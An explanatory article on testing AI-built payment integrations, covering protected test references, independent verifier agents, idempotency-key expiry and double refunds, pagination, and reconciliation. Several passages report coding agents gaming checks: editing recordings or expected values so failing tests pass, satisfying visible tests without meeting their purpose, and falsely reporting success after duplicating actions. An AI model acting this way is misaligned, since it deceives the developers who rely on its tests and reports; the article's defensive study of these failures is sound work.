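If a developer records the 25-hour repeat, the recording will show that ExamplePay created a second refund, `re_2`, where the agent expected `re_1`. A test that replays the recording and requires matching identifiers will fail. The agent could then fix the weekly job, or it could change `re_2` to `re_1` in the recording. The edited recording would show what the agent expected instead of what ExamplePay did, but its name, format and date would be the same.

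Every outside check compares the agent's work with a reference, and it becomes an inside check once the agent writes that reference or can change it. *TinyMonOS* (2026), which describes an operating system and a compiler, both built by AI, warns that code which writes and reads its own data "agrees with itself even when wrong". It recommends testing against code the agent did not write, such as the Linux kernel.

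Researchers have seen agents edit expected values to make failing tests pass. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared pull requests (proposed code changes) from agents and people. Agents added assertions to 23.5% of the existing tests they changed, compared with 19.6% for people, but the data were not enough to tell which group weakened tests more. Restricting edits to the reference is still sensible, because one wrong edit can disable a check without any visible failure.

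### Where each reference should come from

The shop might keep six references for its ExamplePay integration:

| Reference | Who should produce it | Record of its origin | Review of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema copy | ExamplePay | Version, download date and hash | The build server downloads the file again and compares |
| Lock file | The package manager | Address and hash of each package | A person approves new packages, and a tool checks the addresses |
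| Type declarations | The library's developers | The library's entry in the lock file | Stubtest compares any local declarations with the library |
| Contract file | The shop's own tests | Version of the shop's code | ExamplePay replays the new contract |
| Recording | The recorder, from real traffic | Date, and whether the traffic was live or sandbox | The developer makes a new recording |
| Clone | Anyone, including the agent | Dated responses from the real service | The clone has to match those responses again |

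A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and in practice any edit to the file changes it. For the schema copy, the shop can store one in a small record next to the file:

```yaml
file: examplepay-openapi.yaml
source: ExamplePay developer site, API version 41
fetched: 2026-11-20
sha256: 9f2c41...
```

If the agent adds `notify_customer` to the schema copy, the copy's hash no longer matches the one on record. But an agent that can edit the schema can usually edit the record too, so the build server should fetch the file directly from ExamplePay. When ExamplePay's schema is wrong, the shop's developers can put the correction in a separate file, with the live response that justifies it. SmartBear's *Publish the provider contract to Swagger Contract Testing* describes how providers publish their OpenAPI file with the results of testing the service against it. This gives customers some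 evidence that the file is accurate as well as genuine.

Lock files already contain much of this information. According to npm's *package-lock.json*, npm generates the file automatically and records each package's source address and hash. The hash ensures that later installations get the same package, but if the agent installs an attacker's package, npm records the hash of the malware. *A CLI to lint a lockfile for security policies* points out that lock files are also hard for people to review because their format is meant for machines. The tool it describes can check that every package comes from an approved host. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (2025) found Go's format particularly readable because it separates the list of packages from their hashes.

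The contract file is different because the agent is supposed to write the shop's expectations, but it must not produce the result of the replay. Pact's *Provider verification results* explains that developers can publish results only for contracts that came from the broker, not for local files, and recommends publishing only from the build server. Pact's *Conceptual Overview* explains that when a contract's contents change, the broker gives it a new version, which the provider has to verify. A reviewer should still look for loosened expectations, such as a rule that no longer requires exactly `re_1`.

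Recorders usually date their files. VCR's *Automatic Re-recording*, part of the manual for a Ruby recorder, describes a setting that replaces any recording older than a chosen interval, such as seven days. This works well for most exchanges but would ruin the 25-hour exchange if the new recording left out the delay. VCR.py, a similar tool for Python, has a mode that only replays recordings and raises an error for any new request.

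An agent can safely build a clone of a service if someone protects the evidence of how the real service behaves. LocalStack's *Parity Testing* describes how developers of the AWS emulator protect theirs. They run a test on AWS, save the responses with the date, then run the same test on the emulator and compare the results. They must not edit the saved responses by hand, only update them by rerunning the test on AWS.

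Before comparing, the software replaces values that change on every run, such as identifiers. If it replaced every refund identifier with the same word, it would hide the difference between `re_1` and `re_2`. LocalStack can number the replacements instead, so a repeated identifier keeps its number and a new identifier gets the next number. A clone that returned the original refund after 25 hours would then fail the comparison. Developers can also exclude particular tests or fields, so a new exclusion needs the same review as a change to the saved responses.

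### Who may approve a change

On GitHub, a project can name "code owners" for particular files and require one of them to approve any change, as GitHub's *About code owners* explains. The shop's rules might be:

```text
/references/           @shop/payments-team
/.github/CODEOWNERS    @shop/payments-team
```

The second line protects the rules. Without it, an agent could remove the first line in one change and edit the schema in the next. Microsoft's *Enforce governance with GitHub controls* also recommends owner review of sensitive files, along with automated checks that must pass before a change is merged.

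Someone other than the developer who requested the change also has to approve it. GitHub enforces this for its Copilot agent in projects that require approvals, according to *Review Copilot output*. But since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's code reviewer approve changes, an option that is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). A team that turns it on should still require a person's approval for the references.

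The main burden of these rules is probably on people's attention. A reviewer who receives a 3,000-line schema update every week is unlikely to read it all. If the build server has confirmed that the file is identical to ExamplePay's, the reviewer can concentrate on corrections, exclusions and loosened rules, which are much shorter.

### Testing by a separate agent

Protecting a reference doesn't help with behaviour that no test covers, and the agent that built the integration usually chooses the tests. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) measured the effect of having a separate agent write the tests.

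The study used three small Python services, each with ten written requirements, a correct reference version and a few tests that the builder could see. Sion and April wrote the service that handles documents and payments, and Mistral and Qwen models wrote the two for room bookings and equipment loans. Together the services had 46 seeded faults. Each fault was a small edit to the reference version, and the edited version passed the visible tests but failed a hidden test suite.

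In five runs per service, Claude Sonnet 5.5 built the program and wrote its own tests, with up to five rounds of revision. Verifiers then wrote further tests without access to the builder's conversation or tests. Most used the same Claude model in a fresh context, and one used GPT-5.5. The table gives the share of seeded faults that each set of tests detected:

| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | Average |
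|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Claude, requirements only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Claude, requirements and code together | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Claude, requirements first, then code | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, requirements first, then code | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

Before the main runs, Sion and April had registered a comparison between the builder's tests and those of the Claude verifier that saw the requirements first and then the code. The verifier detected 11 of the faults more often, the builder detected one more often, and they tied on 34. If neither were better, each of the 12 untied faults would be like a coin toss. There is one way for all 12 to favour the same side and 12 ways for 11 of them to do so, so the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is:

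*p* = 2 × (1 + 12) / 2^12 ≈ 0.006

The correction for the study's two planned comparisons leaves this value at 0.006. But the result rests on only 12 faults, seven in the booking service and none in the loans service.

The other planned comparison was between the two verifiers that saw the requirements first, Claude and GPT-5.5. Claude detected 13 faults more often than GPT-5.5 did, and the two tied on the other 33. Using a model from another provider therefore didn't improve detection. With only one pair of models, the study can't separate the effect of a different provider from a difference in ability.

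Two of the seeded faults tied idempotency keys or page markers to a login session instead of the user. The builder's tests detected neither fault in five runs, while the Claude verifier detected them in 6 of 10 chances. The builder had correctly tied the keys and markers to the user but had not tested this, so a later change could have broken it unnoticed.

The builder's programs were correct in all 15 runs, so the study measures gaps in the tests rather than mistaken assumptions shared by the code and tests. It also involved no outside interface that the agents could misunderstand. Detection rates were much lower when models tested faulty programs that models had written. Konstantinou and colleagues found rates of 14% or 25%, depending on the workflow. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reported at most about 30%, even with a written specification.

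### What the verifier sees and sends back

Sion and April propose that a verifier write its first tests before it sees the code, so that the builder's interpretation can't influence them. Their detection rates don't show a benefit from this rule alone. The verifier that had the code from the start did slightly better than the one that never saw it. However, the builder's code was correct, so it couldn't mislead the verifier that had it, and that verifier also received mutants its tests had missed.

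Working from the requirements first also helped verifiers spot open questions, and those that did so raised at least one in 91% of runs. For example, the requirements for the payments service deliberately left open whether an empty idempotency key was valid. The Claude verifier that saw the requirements before the code asked about this in all five runs. The builder, GPT-5.5 and the verifier that had the code from the start never did. For an integration, the shop could ask ExamplePay's support team such a question or test it in the sandbox.

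A further rule is that the builder should receive counterexamples, not tests. A counterexample for the refund might contain:

- **Guarantee:** repeating a refund request never pays the customer twice.
- **Requests:** refund 2,500 cents of charge `ch_9` with the key `order-17`, then repeat the request 25 hours later.
- **Observed:** the refunded amount is 5,000 cents.

A counterexample lets the builder reproduce the fault but gives it no test to edit and no suggested fix. After the builder repairs the program, the verifier reruns its full set of tests. The builder gets only a counterexample because agents sometimes satisfy visible tests without meeting their purpose. *SpecBench* (2026) measures this problem as the gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests. Sion and April used counterexamples with every verifier, so their study can't show how much this restriction helps.

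StrongDM often keeps its scenarios, which describe a user's task from start to finish, outside the codebase because, as McCarthy observes, an agent can lazily rewrite a test to match the code if the two are stored together. Willison compares the hidden scenarios to testing by an outside quality-assurance team. StrongDM has a language model estimate what share of the runs would satisfy the user, instead of requiring fixed results.

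Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the model judging the runs may share the builder's blind spots. Hiding a scenario also does not correct errors in the clone it runs on, so StrongDM still has to compare its clones with the live services.

### False alarms and slower repairs

Separate verifiers can be wrong too. In Sion and April's study, 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests were false oracles, meaning they rejected the correct reference version, compared with 0.6% of the builder's own tests. Most of the verifiers' false oracles required something the specification had left open, such as accepting passwords with characters that can't be encoded.

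Small error rates matter because one wrong test can block a release. If each of 100 tests had an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong test would be about 50%. Tests written by the Claude verifier that saw the requirements first and then the code blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs, while GPT-5.5's tests blocked none.

Those counts come from a corrected analysis. The study's software had run some tests without their arguments, so those tests failed on every program. This error caused 282 of the 323 apparent false oracles and raised the number of blocked programs from 8 to 14. In one run, the builder identified the problem, rejected the counterexamples and left its code unchanged. A builder should therefore be able to dispute a counterexample, and a person should settle the dispute. Verification used between 67,000 and 126,000 extra tokens per run.

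Withholding feedback can leave more of the work unfinished. In *Building to the Test*, agents rebuilt a data table as a reusable library, and a hidden test suite checked 222 behaviours. Without access to the suite, the agents got between 148 and 189 right. When they could run it and see the names of the tests that failed, they got 221 or 222 right in 11 of 12 runs. But in seven of those runs, the demonstration page did some of the library's work. Counterexamples give a builder more information than test names do, but the study did not try them.

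### Two agents with the same document

A fresh context or a different model can't supply facts that are missing from the source. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of these shared errors came from difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification.

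*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across twelve models and 224 programming problems. Letting five programs vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Voting helped more in the experiment by Ron and colleagues, where it cut average failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Extra agents can therefore catch slips and omissions, but they help less when the document itself causes the error. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) likewise concludes that writing a correct specification still needs a person.

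Suppose ExamplePay's documentation described repeated requests as always safe and left out the 24-hour limit. A verifier from another provider, writing tests from that page before seeing any code, might still test a repeat after 25 hours, but the test would expect the original refund, `re_1`. It would pass on a clone another agent built from the same page and fail in a sandbox with ExamplePay's production settings.

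## Errors that satisfy every interface check

Suppose the agent has replaced the invented package, method and field. Everything the shop's code calls now exists, every request matches ExamplePay's schema, and a refund in the sandbox goes through, but the weekly job can still pay a customer twice. Other integrations also use a real interface correctly but change the wrong record, read only part of a list, or take payments in a way that doesn't suit the business.

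Researchers at Columbia DAPLab found several such faults when they built more than 15 applications with five coding tools, in tests up to November 2025. They sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns and emphasized three: code that hides errors from users, misapplied business rules, and mistakes that multiply as a codebase grows. They don't report how often each pattern occurred, so their examples don't show how likely each one is.

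### The wrong record, or only some of the records

In one of the Columbia examples, a database stores two identifiers for each ticket, a `firestore_id` and a `jira_id`. To update a ticket's status in Jira, the agent's code should send the `jira_id`, but it sends the `firestore_id`. The update function exists, and a schema that requires text accepts either value. A contract test could also pass if the agent's provider state specifies a ticket with the Firestore identifier, because the provider's setup code will then create that ticket before the replay.

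A sandbox run on a real ticket would normally fail, because Jira has no ticket under that identifier. But the agent's code may hide the failure. In a journal application from the same study, the agent used a placeholder for the API key, so every call failed. Users saw a prepared sentence instead of a summary of their entry.

The mistake is harder to notice when both identifiers belong to the same service. If a customer has two charges, `ch_9` and `ch_12`, and the shop's code picks the wrong one, ExamplePay will refund it without an error. To catch this, a sandbox test needs two charges, and it should check that only the intended one was refunded.

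Lists cause a similar problem because many services return them in pages. A list request to Stripe returns 10 objects by default and at most 100, according to Stripe's *Pagination*. Stripe's *How pagination works* explains that the client has to check the `has_more` field and, if it is true, request the next page.

Suppose ExamplePay works the same way, and the agent takes a sensible precaution against double refunds by changing the weekly job to download the week's refunds and resend only those missing from the list. If the shop made 37 refunds and the job reads only the first page, it will treat 27 completed refunds as missing and send them again. ExamplePay will repeat each one whose key has expired, if enough of the original charge remains unrefunded.

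A program that reads only the first page of ten refunds misses the rest, but the response it receives is accurate and matches the schema, in which `has_more: true` is an ordinary value. A sandbox run usually passes too, because test accounts rarely hold more than ten refunds. *The Integration Test Mirage*, from tianpan.co, gives the example of an export that returned 200 of 14,000 records without an error. A test can catch this by creating 11 refunds, or by creating two and setting the page size to one, and then counting how many the program processed.

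### A refund that happens twice

Fault (d), the belief that a repeated refund request is always safe, can lead to a double refund as follows:

1. At noon on Monday, the shop asks ExamplePay to refund 2,500 cents of charge `ch_9`, with the key `order-17`.
2. ExamplePay makes the refund, `re_1`, but its response never arrives, and the shop's request times out.
3. At noon on Tuesday, ExamplePay deletes the key.
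4. On Sunday, the weekly job finds no confirmation and sends the same request with the same key.
5. ExamplePay treats it as new, makes a second refund, `re_2`, and returns status 201.

The customer has received $50 instead of $25. If the shop had sent no key, a retry within seconds would have had the same result. ExamplePay's schema requires the key, so a schema check would catch that omission, but some schemas don't require it. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a checkout interface whose Model Context Protocol version leaves the key optional. The researchers built a valid request without one and used a formal model to show that replaying it could repeat both the payment and the order.

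After a timeout, the shop can't tell whether ExamplePay never received the request, has completed it or is still working on it. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, state when a retry is justified. Let *W* be the set of situations consistent with what the client knows. The client may retry if:

the key protects the repeat, or, in every *w* in *W*, the first attempt has ended without any effect

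A key protects a retry only if it repeats the same operation with the same contents while the provider still stores the key. A retry on Monday afternoon is protected, so it meets the first condition. By Sunday neither condition holds, because the key has expired and *W* still includes the situation in which the refund succeeded.

### The property to test

Let σ be a sequence of requests, responses and delays, and let *n*ᵢ(σ) be the number of times ExamplePay carried out refund *i*. Once the weekly job has run, a test should check that:

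*n*ᵢ(σ) = 1 for every refund *i* that the shop intended to make

Requiring exactly one refund, instead of at most one, also catches a job that avoids duplicates by never retrying.

A check cannot detect a duplicate refund if it examines each request and its response separately and passes a sequence whenever every pair passes. It must accept the refund request *q* with the response `re_1`, which is a correct first refund. It must also accept *q* with the response `re_2`, because ExamplePay generates its own identifiers and could have returned that one for a correct first refund. A sequence containing both pairs therefore passes, even though the customer has received two refunds. Schema validation has this limitation, as do contract tests that replay each interaction independently.

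Comparing the responses with each other isn't enough either. In the example, the shop gets a timeout and later a successful refund, which is exactly what it would get if the first request had never arrived. The test therefore has to check the charge's balance, as in the earlier sandbox test:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(lost=st.sampled_from(["nothing", "request", "response"]),
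       hours=st.integers(0, 192))
def test_each_refund_happens_once(lost, hours):
    clone = ExamplePayClone()              # deletes keys after 24 hours
    charge = clone.charges.create(amount=8000, card="test_card")
    clone.lose_next(lost)
    start_refund(clone, charge["id"], 2500, key="order-17")
    clone.advance_clock(hours=hours)
    run_weekly_job(clone)
    after = clone.charges.retrieve(charge["id"])
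    assert after["amount_refunded"] == 2500
```

Hypothesis, a Python testing library, runs this test with many combinations of what goes missing and how long the job waits. When the response goes missing and the job waits 24 hours or more, the refunded amount is 5,000 and the test fails.

Whether a test exposes this fault depends on the range of delays it covers. Sharma (2026), in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*, studied the same fault in programs that process streams of payments and may repeat some of them after a crash. Simulating outages of up to five minutes exposed only 15% of the defects, and exposing all of them required outages of up to 12 hours. These figures come from 630 configurations that Sharma generated, not from real companies' systems. Still, testing the weekly job with a one-minute delay would miss fault (d) because the delay is too short.

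Sharma's own method doesn't need a simulated outage. It compares two durations, the provider's key lifetime *L* and the greatest age *H* at which the program might repeat a request. A double payment is possible when:

*L* < *H*

For the shop, *L* is 24 hours and *H* is at least seven days, so a developer who knew both numbers could find the fault without running anything. The numbers are hard to collect because *L* is in the provider's documentation, while *H* depends on settings in several files and on an assumption about how long the program might be down. Sharma also ran 16 of the predicted failures on a real message system with a stand-in payment provider. All 16 occurred, and the second charges disappeared when the stand-in never deleted its keys.

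Running the job every hour would reduce *H*, but an outage over a long weekend would raise it again. A more reliable fix is to look up the charge's refunds before resending any request whose key may have expired. Wix's optional parameter offers similar protection, because a request fails if the caller's figure for earlier refunds differs from Wix's records, regardless of the key's age.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that no policy of checking and then retrying can rule out duplicates if the first request may still be in progress and its maximum delay is unknown. A lookup finds nothing while the request is in progress, just as it would if the request had never arrived. In simulations, leading models that made the calls themselves duplicated an action in 0.5% of cases when only the confirmation went missing, but in 56% when the original request was still in progress.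 Offering a key for every action reduced duplicates across the tested faults from 28% to 4%. The agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action. A refund request that is several days old is unlikely to still be in progress, so a lookup before retrying is a reasonable repair.

### Refunds that fail after they succeed

A provider can also accept a request and then fail to complete it. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* explains that a refund fails if the customer's bank can't process it, such as when the account has closed. Stripe then sends a `refund.failed` event and returns the money to the business, which can take up to 30 days. The business has to find another way to pay the customer. Stripe's *Understanding refund statuses* states that "Refunded" doesn't guarantee that the money has arrived.

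For some payment methods, a Stripe refund's status can go from `succeeded` back to `requires_action` when a bank returns the money. Code that treats `succeeded` as final would leave the customer without the refund. The original response was correct when Stripe sent it, so schema and contract checks pass, and an ordinary sandbox run ends long before the failure. A test should make a refund, then deliver the failure event and check that the shop reopens the case.

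Bank debits carry the opposite risk. If the shop refunds a customer whose bank is also reversing the payment after a dispute, the customer may receive the money twice. An idempotency key can't prevent this, because the second credit doesn't come from a repeated request. To catch this, a test would need to combine a refund with a dispute over the same payment.

### Old interfaces that still work

An interface can be out of date for years before its provider turns it off. In the Stripe keynote *Advancing developer craft*, Michelle Bu shows a coding agent setting up subscriptions through an interface Stripe deprecated in 2019. She also reports that agents consistently recommend PaymentIntents, although Stripe now has a simpler alternative, Checkout Sessions. She attributes this to outdated training data and gives no figures.

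Stripe's *Compare the Checkout Sessions and Payment Intents APIs* describes PaymentIntents as a supported choice for advanced integrations, but one that leaves tax, discounts and currency conversion to the developer. If an agent chose it and left out tax, every payment would succeed but charge the wrong total. The earlier checks would all pass because the methods exist and the requests are valid. A sandbox payment would also pass unless the test compared the total with one that included tax.

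Warnings seem to do little to correct such choices. Stripe's *You can't whisper at an AI agent* describes about a dozen experiments from early 2026. Agents ignored warnings that Stripe added to its API's responses, for example about a deprecated parameter, but reliably corrected their requests when the API returned an error for an outdated version. A project can apply this by making its build fail on any use of a deprecated interface. Choosing PaymentIntents would need its own project rule, such as requiring a written reason.

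### Payments that miss the business's purpose

Some business rules are not encoded in any interface. In another Columbia example, a shop wanted to take 10% off any order over $40, but the agent applied the discount only to individual items over $40. A customer who bought three $20 items would have been charged $60 instead of $54. The payments company would accept either amount, so a test can catch the error only if someone who knows the rule supplies the expected total.

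Stripe's *Reading the signals*, by David Benchi, who reviews large customers' integrations, describes a program that reserved money on the customer's card before the customer's browser created the order. If the customer closed the page between the two steps, the money stayed reserved without an order, and no error appeared. A sandbox run that finishes the purchase would never reach this state. To catch the fault, a test has to stop the browser after the reservation and check that no money stays reserved without an order.

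Benchi recommends that businesses write such rules as code and run them on every build. One of his examples requires each held payment to carry an order number. As written, the rule checks only that the field isn't empty, so a number for a nonexistent order would pass. Another checks that the program subscribes to events about delayed payments, but not that it handles them correctly. Rules like these can catch omissions, but the interrupted purchase would still need its own test.

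*Alipay-PIBench* (Ying, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well coding agents meet a payment company's requirements. It gave six models nine projects, each with a basic task (make the payment work) and an advanced one (handle risks such as repeated notifications and unsafe refunds). With Alipay's written guidance, the models' average scores ranged from 69% to 91%. The guidance raised scores by about ten points on average.

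On the advanced tasks, the programs passed 97% of the end-to-end checks, which run the payment, but only 61% of the checks in which a language model judged payment safety and consistent records. Ying and colleagues caution that the two sets cover different requirements, so the difference doesn't show that one method is stricter. The gap reversed on the basic task for reserving money on a card, where programs passed 96% of the model-judged checks and 39% of the end-to-end ones. The two kinds of checks evidently find different faults, and a high score on either is weak evidence about the other.

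### Checks that continue after release

Reconciliation compares the consumer's records with the provider's. Each day, the shop could download all of ExamplePay's refunds and match them with its own by order number:

| Difference | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Only ExamplePay has the refund | A lost response, or a request sent twice |
| Only the shop has it | The request never arrived, or the program recorded an error as a success |
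| The amounts differ | A pricing or conversion mistake |
| The statuses differ | The refund failed later |

For fault (d), a daily comparison could prevent the second refund. On Tuesday it would find `re_1` and record the refund as complete, so the job would have nothing to resend on Sunday. A monthly comparison would find both refunds only after the customer had received them.

Crash tests of AI agents' actions in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) suggest that protection against duplicates alone isn't enough to establish whether an action succeeded. With this protection but no reconciliation, the outcome remained uncertain in all 99 compared trials on Windows. With reconciliation, the system recovered in all 99.

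The comparison has to cover every page of ExamplePay's list and allow for records that arrive late. Since refunds can fail weeks later, the shop should also recheck older refunds. The comparison can still miss an error that both sets of records share, such as a mix-up of cents and dollars that leaves the same number in each. Checking the records against the bank statement would reveal the error, but only after the money had moved.

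Limited release means giving the new integration to a few customers first. It limits the harm, and it quickly finds faults that affect every transaction, such as a missing tax calculation, provided someone checks the totals. It is much weaker against rare faults. If a fault affects a share *f* of refunds, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* refunds is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a double refund happens once in 10,000 refunds and the trial group makes 100 refunds a week, the chance of seeing one in a given week is about 1%. The trial also has to run for longer than a week, or the weekly job may never retry anything. There appear to be no published measurements of how many faults limited release finds in agent-built integrations.

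With production monitoring, the shop can check live responses against the schema and raise an alert for an undeclared field, a new status or a rise in errors from one endpoint. This can reveal a change by the provider soon after it reaches customers. tianpan.co also suggests tracking how many retries each user request causes and how often a batch of operations only partly succeeds.

Many of the faults in this section produce no errors, so the shop also needs to monitor business results. In one case Benchi describes, a company's card approval rate appeared to be 43% when it was really above 90%, because its program kept retrying cards that could never succeed, such as expired ones. For example, if 90 of 100 payments succeed and the program retries each of the 10 failed payments 11 times, the records will show 90 approvals in 210 attempts, or 43%. Benchi notes that such signals tend to arrive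 after the money has moved.

Fault (d) would not trigger an alert for errors or unexpected fields, because `re_2` is an ordinary refund with status 201. The shop could instead raise an alert whenever two refunds have the same order number and amount. This rule would sometimes flag a customer who returned two identical items, so a person would have to check each alert. For a real duplicate, the alert would arrive on Sunday, after ExamplePay had made the second refund.
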